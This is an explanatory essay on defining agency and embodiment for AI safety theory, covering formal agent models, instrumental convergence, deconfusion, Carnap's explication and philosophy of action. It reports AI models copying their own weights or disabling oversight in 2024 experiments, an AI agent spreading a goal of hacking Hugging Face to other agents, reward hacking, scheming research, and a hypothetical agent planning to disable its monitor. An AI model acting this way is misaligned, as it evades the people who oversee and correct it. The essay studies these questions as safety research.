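# Defining agency and embodiment for AI safety theory

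## Agents, bodies and why AI safety needs to define them

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. Agency is the capacity that makes a system an agent. Both words come from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive. A person is an agent, and on most accounts a dog is too. Researchers disagree about whether bacteria, thermostats and chatbots are agents.

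AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, relies heavily on the idea of an agent, because many of its best-known arguments and much of its mathematics concern agents. Yet the field has no agreed definition of one. Researchers disagree about what a system needs besides acting to count as an agent, whether it needs a body, and where it stops and its environment starts. The environment is everything outside the agent that can affect it or be affected by it.

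In law and economics, an agent is instead a person who acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal, as an estate agent sells a house for its owner. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) lists this legal sense among five now in use. Another is the industry's "agentic AI", a product that perceives, reasons, acts and learns with the help of a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) points out that anyone who acts for somebody else must first be able to act. So the basic sense is the one to define first.

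### The agent-environment loop

Textbooks describe an agent by a loop in which it receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. The description also needs a way to mark some outcomes as better than others, and AI researchers use rewards or utility functions for this. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, while a utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The sum of the rewards in a run is one simple utility function.

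Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook gives a very small example in a later edition of the chapter *Intelligent Agents*. A vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, A and B. It observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One complete policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Russell and Norvig award one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps.

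Suppose that both squares start dirty, that the agent starts on A, and that scoring follows each action. The agent sucks up the dirt (one point), moves right (one point) and sucks again. From that third action on, both squares are clean and the agent earns two points per step for 998 steps. The total is 1 + 1 + 998 × 2 = 1,998, the highest score possible from this start. If every move subtracts one point, the same policy ends with only 1,000, because it keeps moving between the clean squares and makes 998 moves in all. A policy that stops once both squares are clean ends with 1,997. Stopping at the right moment takes memory, since the current square gives no information about the other one. This is why a policy generally takes the whole history of observations as its input.

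The choice of score matters too. If the designer awards points for the amount of dirt collected, the best policy is to clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again.

Levine (2026) states the picture formally in *Math for AI Safety*. The history of observations and actions so far is *h*, the probability that the policy picks action *a* after *h* is π(*a* | *h*), and a complete run of the world, including the parts the agent cannot see, is τ. A utility function *u* gives each run a number *u*(τ). The agent's model of the world and a policy together determine how likely each run is, and the ideal agent picks the policy that maximizes the expected value of *u*(τ).

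*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, defines the agent's goal in terms of a reward that is part of the loop between agent and environment. At time *t* the agent sees a state *S*ₜ and takes an action *A*ₜ. It then receives a reward *R*ₜ₊₁ and enters a new state *S*ₜ₊₁. A function *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of the next state *s′* and reward *r* after action *a* in state *s*. In the simplest case, the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

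Both versions assume that the line between agent and environment has already been drawn. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually fall outside the agent, and so does the calculation of its reward. Sutton and Barto add that the line can be drawn in different places for different purposes. The loop can model an agent once somebody has picked one out, but it provides no test for whether a given thing is an agent.

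### Four early definitions

Researchers working on robots and software agents in the 1990s made many attempts at such a test. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave the broadest definition, in the first edition of their chapter *Intelligent Agents*. Pattie Maes included goals in her definition in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (1994). In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) modelled agent and environment as two coupled systems that jointly produce the agent's behaviour. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes his definition, which requires a body. Franklin and Graesser reviewed about ten definitions before proposing their own, in which an agent's actions must affect what it senses later.

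A payroll program, which Franklin and Graesser use as their running test, shows how the four differ.

| Definition from | An agent is | Words left undefined | Is a payroll program an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors | perceive, act | Yes, if reading input is perceiving and writing output is acting |
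| Maes | a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex, dynamic environment | try, goal | Unclear |
| Beer, in Barandiaran and colleagues | an embodied system that pursues goals by its own actions, in long-term interaction with its environment | embodied, goal, own actions | No, unless a computer counts as a body |
| Franklin and Graesser | a system within and part of an environment, which senses it and acts on it over time, following its own agenda and affecting what it will sense | sense, act, own agenda | No, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and stops |

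Russell and Norvig accept that their definition is broad. They describe a clock as a degenerate agent whose observations are always empty, and they call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. This is reasonable for a textbook on designing programs, since a designer already knows what the program is for. It is less helpful to someone trying to predict what an unfamiliar system will do.

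Requiring an agent to have goals rules out other systems only to the extent that we can say what a goal is. For Maes, a goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximise or an internal need to keep within bounds. It can also be an observable pattern in behaviour that no single structure inside the system explains, in which case an observer has to decide which patterns count. For example, a payroll program reliably produces correct payslips, but the word "tries" is too vague to settle whether the program tries to produce them.

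Franklin and Graesser's test is the most specific of the four, but its results still depend on how one reads its terms. Payroll software commonly reads back the year-to-date totals it wrote the month before, so its output affects its later input, unless one decides that its own records are not part of its environment. A thermostat passes, as Franklin and Graesser note. In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) tried to say what acting is by distinguishing actors from instruments. The carpenter, the user of a payroll program and the thermostat all act, while the hammer and the payroll program are instruments. He also held that only autonomous agents produce actions, but his definition of an autonomous agent already contains the word "acts", so the two definitions are circular.

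Barandiaran and colleagues object that most early definitions of agency rest on intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal, so anyone who wants to know whether a system is an agent must first clarify those words. They propose three conditions for agency that even a very simple living system can meet.

Later work has not ended the dispute. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) find that recent definitions of agentic AI mainly add two requirements: the system must be able to break a complex task into parts and carry them out with little supervision. They find that these definitions leave the older terms as unclear as before. Their own account requires a system to adapt when the results of its actions change, which excludes the thermostat that Franklin and Graesser admitted. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is stricter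 still, requiring five elements: standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what is significant, constrained selection among actions, and revision after feedback. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent has therefore changed several times in thirty years because the definitions have changed.

### Embodiment and embeddedness

The word "embodied" in Beer's definition raises a separate difficulty, because people often confuse embodiment with embeddedness. An embodied agent has a body through which it senses and acts, whereas an embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so it is made of the same stuff and that world can change the agent.

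A robot that picks up cans with an arm and gripper is clearly embodied. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the word for the hardware with which an agent acts and perceives, including its sensors, its motors and even the tools in its hand. Less typical cases are open to dispute. The same paper allows the body to be simulated when the environment is virtual. Usage in robotics is no more settled. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes physical AI from embodied AI, but begins by acknowledging that researchers have not agreed on what physical AI is.

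Sumpy, a program from the 1990s that Franklin describes, is an example of embeddedness without a robot body. It lives in the file system of a Unix computer and senses by issuing commands that list files or report its current directory. It wanders between directories, compresses some files, backs up others, and puts itself to sleep when the machine is busy. Like any Unix program, it is stored data and a running process on the machine it tends, so another user can edit or delete it, a full disk can hamper it, and in principle a program of this kind could compress its own code by mistake.

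Franklin's use of "embodied" shows how easily the terms can be confused. He argued that software with no physical body can still be embodied if its mechanisms are matched to its environment so that it can sense what affects its needs and act to meet them. He was describing how a system fits its surroundings, so a system that is embodied in his sense may or may not have a physical body.

The vacuum cleaner illustrates the opposite combination. It has a body of sorts, but the model places its policy outside the two-square world, so nothing in that world can alter the rule "if dirty, suck". Water can ruin a real vacuum cleaner's circuits, and its owner can install new software. Every real agent, whether a robot or a program, is embedded, and the standard loop leaves this out.

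### Why safety arguments depend on the answer

Instrumental convergence is one of the central arguments in AI safety. It concerns a system that pursues a goal and is good at working out which actions lead to it. Staying in operation and having more energy, money or computing power help with almost any goal, so such a system will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless something in its goals weighs against doing so. This puts it in conflict with people who want to switch it off or who need the same resources. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or to have a built-in wish to survive.

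Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is a toy example. Its battery is either high or low. At each step it can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go back and recharge. Each can earns one point. If the battery runs flat during a search, the robot finds no cans on that step and loses three points, and somebody rescues and recharges it.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses letters for the remaining quantities, so suppose a search brings in three cans on average, waiting brings in one, and every search has an even chance of using up a level of charge. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low then averages 2 points a step in the long run. One that always searches averages 1.5, and one that always waits averages 1.

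The penalty for a flat battery is only part of the reason recharging is better than always searching. Without the penalty or the rescuer, a robot with a flat battery would stay where it is and collect nothing more. The recharging robot would still average 2 cans a step, while the one that always searches would eventually run flat and its long-run average would fall to zero. The recharging robot is rewarded only for cans, not for keeping itself running, but it has to be running to collect them.

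The conclusion follows only for a robot that chooses actions for their effect on how many cans it will collect. A robot that followed a fixed timetable of searches would recharge only at the scheduled times, however many cans it lost. The prediction therefore depends on the kind of system, which the word "agent" alone does not specify. A thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, but nobody should expect it to resist being unplugged. With a demanding definition, somebody might dismiss a dangerous system because it lacks one of five listed elements, even though that element has no bearing on whether the system would resist being switched off.

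The question is now practical because AI agents browse the web, write and run code and carry out complex projects. Levine reports that, on one set of software tasks, AI systems in 2019 succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person seconds. By May 2026, they had the same success rate at tasks that would take about sixteen hours, and the growth in task length has recently sped up. He also describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent, rather than a human, supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and hundreds of other AI agents adopted it.

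Miehling and colleagues also cite some evidence of the behaviour that the argument predicts. In experiments from 2024, some models, given the opportunity, tried to copy their own weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds) or disabled oversight that got in the way of a goal. These tightly controlled simulations show that models can act this way, but not whether the actions came from a stable goal that would show up elsewhere or from a response to one particular set-up. Answering that requires a testable definition of goal pursuit.

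Levine agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. He finds this old objection to attributing goals to software increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, because when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He adds that beliefs matter as much as goals. A drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza is dangerous if its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. A definition for safety work therefore has to cover a system's beliefs as well as its goals.

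Getting from the everyday word to something that a formal theory can use takes a series of steps:

1. Settle what the definition is for, and what a vague one costs. Researchers call this kind of work deconfusion.
2. Collect test cases. Philosophers of action have supplied many of them.
3. Look for what the simplest agents have in common, and ask whether it is there without an observer to point it out.
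4. Decide whether an agent needs a body.
5. Pick out which part of an AI system is the agent: the trained model, one running copy of it, or the model together with its tools.
6. Place the agent inside the world it acts on, where that world can change it.
7. Test whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.
8. Measure how far a goal explains its behaviour.
9. Prove theorems about the systems that meet the definition.
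10. Ask whether all this has helped, or is likely to help, to make AI safe.

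## What the definition is for, and what vagueness costs

A definition of agency can suit one purpose and fail at another. Russell and Norvig's is useful for designing programs but not for predicting which systems will resist shutdown. Safety researchers need a definition mainly for such predictions, and some also want to use it to prove theorems. Philosophers and safety researchers have both developed methods for making a vague concept exact enough for these uses.

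### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI safety theory, calls this preparatory work "deconfusion". MIRI (2018) described it as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

The main example is infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians couldn't properly explain how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, when subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century resolved the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over, and the whole numbers with eight extra members still pair off with the whole numbers. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, because taking away every whole number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while taking away the even ones leaves infinitely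 many. A student today can learn this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor. MIRI's point is that once somebody has cleared up a confusion, other people can use the result.

MIRI sees the same pattern elsewhere in science. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena through intuitions that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and put the theory into three lines. Archimedes solved what are now calculus problems about two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a method. MIRI also cites Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, which gave calculus rigorous foundations.

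These examples are all successes, picked with hindsight. Faraday and Archimedes also did good work without exact concepts, so AI researchers might prefer to build first and clarify later. MIRI thinks this order is dangerous for AI. Natural selection produced human brains without understanding them, and humans now pursue ice cream and use birth control, although selection favoured only the spread of their genes. Developers could likewise build very capable systems by trial and error, then find that the systems pursue something other than what training rewarded.

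One question MIRI could not resolve is how a game program differs from a system that thinks about the world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, considers only positions on the board, so nobody needs to fear that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some of the dangers begin, roughly, when a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world even though his picture of it is badly mistaken, while a chess program is not, even if its picture of the board is perfect. Researchers disagree about whether clearing up such questions makes AI any safer.

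### Carnap's explication

MIRI's account gives an aim but no criteria for telling a good new concept from a bad one. By 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed such criteria for a method he named explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. The first step is to say which use of the old word is meant. For instance, when the logician Alfred Tarski made "true" exact, he dealt with the word as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

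The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out his four criteria for replacing an old concept with a new one: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness, and simplicity. Each is a matter of degree. The new concept should keep the uses of the old one that matter for the purpose, but it may drop others. For example, the everyday concept of fish once included whales, and biologists removed them because the narrower concept was more useful for research. For Carnap, being exact often meant being stated in logic or mathematics. A concept is fruitful if it can be used to state general laws or prove theorems. Simplicity decides only between candidates that satisfy the other criteria.

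The criteria can conflict. Maes's definition describes a system that "tries" to fulfil goals, which is close to ordinary speech but less exact. Russell and Norvig's definition is simple, but it covers so many things that few interesting laws could hold for all of them.

An explication sometimes replaces one concept with two. Carnap found that scientists who say evidence confirms a hypothesis can mean either that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before, P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*), or that it makes the hypothesis probable, say with P(*H* | *E*) above 50%. An experiment that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 30% confirms it only in the first sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several obvious-sounding rules about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of these rules hold for raised probability and others for high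 probability, so nobody should combine them.

"Agency" may need splitting too. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers, and first warns that the word means different things in the two fields. Engineers use "agent" for a program that carries out tasks on its own, whereas philosophers who write about agency discuss intentions and the mental causes of action. An engineer may therefore call a coding assistant an agent while a philosopher refuses to, even if they agree about everything it does.

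Carnap held that no explication is the correct one, and that several can coexist for different purposes. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of everyday language and disappear once stated precisely. Strawson's objection is a useful test in AI safety. The original worry was that some systems will work against the people who run them, so even an exact theorem about "agents" fails the test if it leaves those systems out.

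Barandiaran and colleagues begin with a list of properties that agents have, but they add that a proper definition must also be generative, meaning that it must name the kind of organisation that produces those properties. For example, "a clear, tasteless liquid that freezes at 0 °C" is good enough for recognising water, but "H₂O" names a structure that explains why water has these properties and that chemists can use to predict how it will behave in untested conditions. They propose defining an agent as a network of mutually sustaining processes that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going. None of these terms presupposes agency, and the listed properties follow from the definition.

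The demand should appeal to safety researchers, who want to predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has observed it. But this particular organisation may not be the right one for their purpose, because a program that pursued a goal ruthlessly and did nothing to sustain itself would fail the definition and could still do a great deal of harm.

### How to work on a definition

In practice, researchers develop a definition in rounds. They state its purpose, check that they disagree about more than how to use a word, propose a version, look for flaws in it and revise it.

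David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, recommends banning the disputed word to check whether a dispute is only about that word's meaning. He starts from an example by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel were, so only the meaning of "go round" is in dispute.

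With the word banned, the two sides look for another sentence that they still dispute and whose truth would help settle the original question, and argue about that instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests labeling the two sides' answers X₁ and X₂ and asking whether they disagree about anything involving X₁ or X₂. The method can fail for very basic concepts. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

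By this test, the argument over thermostats looks verbal. Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent and Miehling and colleagues do not, but both can accept that it responds to temperature, turns the heating on and off, and will not adapt if it is mistakenly wired to an air conditioner. An argument over whether a chatbot is an agent may be substantive. Two researchers who stopped using the word "agent" might still disagree about whether the chatbot picks its answers for the effect they will have on the user, and experiments could provide evidence about that. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so another pair of researchers might find nothing left to argue about. He also grants that words sometimes matter in themselves, above all in law. If a statute regulates "AI agents", a court has to decide what counts as one.

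Researchers can attack a proposed definition by playing a game, which Demski (2022) describes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He took it from a document on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting AI systems to report what they know. A Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, using as few assumptions as possible and making each as plausible as possible. A Breaker looks for cases in which the assumptions hold but the outcome is still bad. Demski thinks of them as partners who map out which plans could work. He reports that when safety researchers play, words such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up, and that confusion about them seems to hold up progress. He recommends that researchers find the words to clarify by sketching a whole plan and seeing which vague terms it depends on.

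The same game works on definitions. Suppose the purpose is to pick out systems that will resist shutdown.

1. The Builder proposes that an agent is any system whose behaviour maximises some utility function. The Breaker answers with a stone. A function that gives 1 to every run in which the stone lies where it is, and 0 to every other run, makes the stone a perfect maximiser.
2. The Builder now requires that the system would behave differently if different behaviour served its goal better. This excludes the stone, and the thermostat with it. The Breaker answers with a chess program, which adapts its moves to its opponent but does nothing to stay switched on.
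3. The Builder adds that the system's picture of the world must include the system itself and what would happen if somebody switched it off.

The Breaker can continue from there, and will probably ask what counts as a picture of the world, a question MIRI tried and failed to answer.

A commenter on Demski's post objected that the game encourages researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they consider only contorted solutions. In the commenter's example, developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. A Breaker will point out that the AI may learn to pursue the reward itself, and researchers may then give up on the method instead of running experiments to find out under what conditions this happens. Demski replied that the Builder is free to make that argument, and that treating every counterexample as fatal is the players' mistake, not a flaw in the game.

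Researchers disagree about how exact the result has to be. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, looks for concepts that hold up however hard a powerful system optimises for them. Demski finds this too restrictive and gives quantilizers as a counterexample. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of the actions that some trusted source might have taken, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Under certain assumptions, the theory behind it gives a guarantee against catastrophe while assuming very little about what a catastrophe is. This example fits Carnap's view that a concept needs explication only if it is too vague for the purpose at hand.

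Researchers can also turn to mathematics too soon. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) describes two mistakes. The first is preferring an inaccurate formal version of a concept to the informal one, and then forgetting the informal one. The second is judging conceptual work by the standards of mathematics. The stone example shows how the first mistake can happen. A utility function looks like a formal version of wanting something, and a researcher who forgot what it was supposed to capture could prove valid theorems that apply to stones, which don't want anything.

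### What vagueness costs

Vague use of the word "agent" makes research harder to compare. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers use it for systems that call software tools, for systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and for systems that adapt over time, even though each kind needs different tests. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and its use of tools. A program that books train tickets by a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the script, not a language model, determines each step.

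Users are uncertain too. Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some people were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it might do. This confusion may come as much from the products as from the word "agent". Even with a perfect definition of the word, a user would not know what a particular program will do next.

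*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how people in AI can also gain from vagueness when a word has two meanings. The public takes an agent to be something that deliberates and may be morally responsible, while a computer scientist can use the word for a program that maps inputs to outputs. A company can advertise with the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and hold that it can happen without any intent to deceive. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when he mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested they use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anybody that the part understood anything.

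LaCroix and colleagues argue mainly from examples of how companies, researchers and journalists write, and the examples make it plausible that readers are misled. They go further when they describe an "agentic" system as just a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats, and conclude that its initiative is only apparent. The description alone doesn't support that conclusion, just as describing a dog as a loop of nerve signals and muscle contractions wouldn't show that it has no initiative. They also think that misleading words sustain fears of superintelligent AI. Some of those fears may depend on the word "agent", but the case of the can-collecting robot depends only on its rewards and its battery.

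Experimental evidence indicates that descriptions of agency affect whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people read that the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80.4 and the user at 42.2 as causes of the harm, and at 78.4 and 45 for blame. The effect sizes (the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between people) were 0.78 for causation and 0.66 for blame.

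The second study divided about 160 people into three groups and varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decides in the story | AI as cause | User as cause | AI's blame | User's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user sets the goal, the AI the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI sets the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

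People blamed the AI 26 points more when it chose the means than when it followed instructions, and they blamed the user 37 points less. They blamed the user more than the AI in the story where the AI only followed instructions (effect size 0.96), and the AI more than the user in the other two stories (0.48 and 0.44). Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference to judgments of causation, even though the AI was seeking power in that story. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in further studies, people saw the human as the greater cause even where the human and the AI did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story lowered ratings of the user as a cause, but not ratings of the AI.

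The stories differ in what the AI does as well as in how they describe it, so the experiment does not show that the label "agent" shifts blame by itself. The stories also all involve the same kind of crime. Still, legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common sense, and a company that exaggerates its product's autonomy may shift blame from people to a program that cannot pay damages.

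Safety research has its own vocabulary dispute, over "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach human language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same faults. LaCroix and colleagues list "scheming" among the words with a convenient double meaning.

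Defenders of this research can describe its results without the disputed word. Some models in the experiments that Miehling and colleagues cite still disabled oversight, which matters whatever we call it, although it remains unclear whether those models had a stable goal. Defenders can also argue that mental words can lead to testable predictions. For example, a model that hides its aims should behave differently when it has evidence that nobody is watching, while a model that merely makes errors should not. The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues therefore applies most to studies that use the word without running such a test.

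### Is a non-agentic AI possible, and would it be safe?

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building Scientist AI, a powerful AI that would not be an agent. It is meant to explain the world without acting in it. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their output. Whether such a system is possible, and whether it would be safe, depends on what "agent" means.

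Under Russell and Norvig's definition, Scientist AI is an agent, because it receives questions and puts out answers, which we can view as perceiving and acting. A clock is also an agent under this definition, so we can't infer anything about how dangerous a system is from the fact that it meets the definition.

Under Anthropic's definition, a non-agentic AI is easy to build. A system that only answers questions one at a time, such as Scientist AI, is non-agentic because it does not direct its own use of tools. But with very little work, somebody else can write a loop that asks Scientist AI which action would best achieve some goal, carries out the answer and then asks again. The whole arrangement then behaves much like an agent, although Scientist AI itself has not changed. Being non-agentic in this sense therefore keeps Scientist AI safe only as long as nobody with bad or careless aims builds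 such a loop.

Suppose instead that an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. The answer then depends on how the developers train the system, and asking only for accuracy may not be enough. Imagine that depositors read its forecasts about a bank. If it announces a 95% chance of failure, they panic and the bank fails 95% of the time. If it announces 10%, they stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. Under squared error, a common scoring rule, the average penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast. A system that chose its answers to keep its future penalties low would therefore announce 95%, making the bank much more likely to fail.

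Developers can remove this incentive by training the system only on past events, which its answers cannot influence. If the trained system does ignore the effects of its answers, it is not an agent in this sense, and it has no incentive to mislead its users or resist shutdown. This is the strongest kind of safety possible under any of the three definitions. It is also the hardest to check, because developers have to know how the system chooses its answers, not just what they are.

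Even then, someone else could build a dangerous system. In *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023), the Breaker objects that if a rival laboratory builds an agentic system six months later, that system may cause the catastrophe, so a question-answering AI also has to help prevent this. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* similarly argues that people who avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents must either keep anyone from ever building them or learn to handle them. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to use Scientist AI for safety research and as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do.

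### Degrees of agency

The example suggests asking how much agency a system has, and of what kind, instead of whether it is an agent. Carnap noted that scientific concepts often develop in this direction, from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a profile with four dimensions: autonomy (how far a system works without outside control), efficacy (how much it can change its environment), goal complexity (how complicated its goals are), and generality (how many domains it works in). Carro and Lagnado used this account in their experiment and varied only autonomy.

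On such a profile, Scientist AI would rate high on generality and low on autonomy and efficacy. Putting it in a loop with tools would raise its autonomy and efficacy but barely change its generality. The profile is more informative than just saying that the system has become an agent, because it shows which properties changed and therefore which ones a regulator or developer might limit.

Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent. They collect tests for each, including an index of how well a system uses software tools. A system earns 1 point each time it makes the best use of a tool, loses half a point for overlooking a better tool, and loses a full point for misusing one. Its score is the total divided by the number of opportunities.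 A system that makes the best use of a tool in seven out of ten opportunities, overlooks a better tool twice and misuses one once scores (7 − 1 − 1) / 10 = 0.5.

Profiles have drawbacks. The two lists share autonomy but differ on much else, and neither provides a way to compare a system that is very autonomous in one narrow domain with one that is general but closely supervised. A theorem that holds only for agents needs a definite condition, so somebody has to choose a cut-off on each scale. Profiles also still depend on the old undefined words, since nobody can rate the complexity of a system's goals without first deciding what a goal is and whether the system has one.

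## What philosophers require of an agent, and the test cases they supply

The definitions so far depend on words such as "act", "goal" and "try", which philosophers of action have studied for decades. Many of them start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm. If somebody tickles you in your sleep, for example, your arm may go up without your raising it.

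### Intentional action and its causes

Most accounts define agency in terms of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). They explained action in general in terms of intentional action, and held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally.

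Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she did not know about. For Anscombe and Davidson, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event under three descriptions. The event is an action because she intended it under at least one of them. Alerting the burglar is therefore something she did, though unintentionally. If she had alerted him by sneezing, the sneeze would not have been an action, because she would not have intended it under any description.

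The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. In Davidson's first version, these states are a desire for some end and a belief that the action will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would be another good reason to go. On Davidson's account, the haircut was Larry's real reason because his desire for it caused him to go and his desire for soda did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain the difference in another way, for instance by saying that Larry would have gone even if Gus had sold no soda.

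The same question arises when a chat model explains an answer, since it may give a good reason that had nothing to do with how it produced the answer. People seem to do this too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones.

Most philosophers now think that beliefs and desires are not enough to produce action. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth and believe that this requires going to the dentist, yet stay home until they intend to go. Later versions of the theory therefore include intentions among the causes of action.

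### When the right causes work in the wrong way

The theory's most persistent problem is defining "in the right way." Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

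Software could produce such a case too. Suppose an AI agent writes out a plan to disable the program that monitors it, and the plan is so long that it fills the computer's memory and crashes the monitor. An investigator who found the plan in the logs would have good reason to worry about the plan, but would be wrong to conclude that the agent had carried it out.

Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing like nervousness in between. But nerve signals come between every intention and movement, so we still need a way to tell which intermediate steps are harmless. Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber letting go on purpose would have adjusted if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips, whereas the nervous climber's fingers would have slipped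 in the same way.

A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Mele and Paul Moser answer that the man did not kill his victim intentionally, because a killing is intentional only if it follows the killer's plan.

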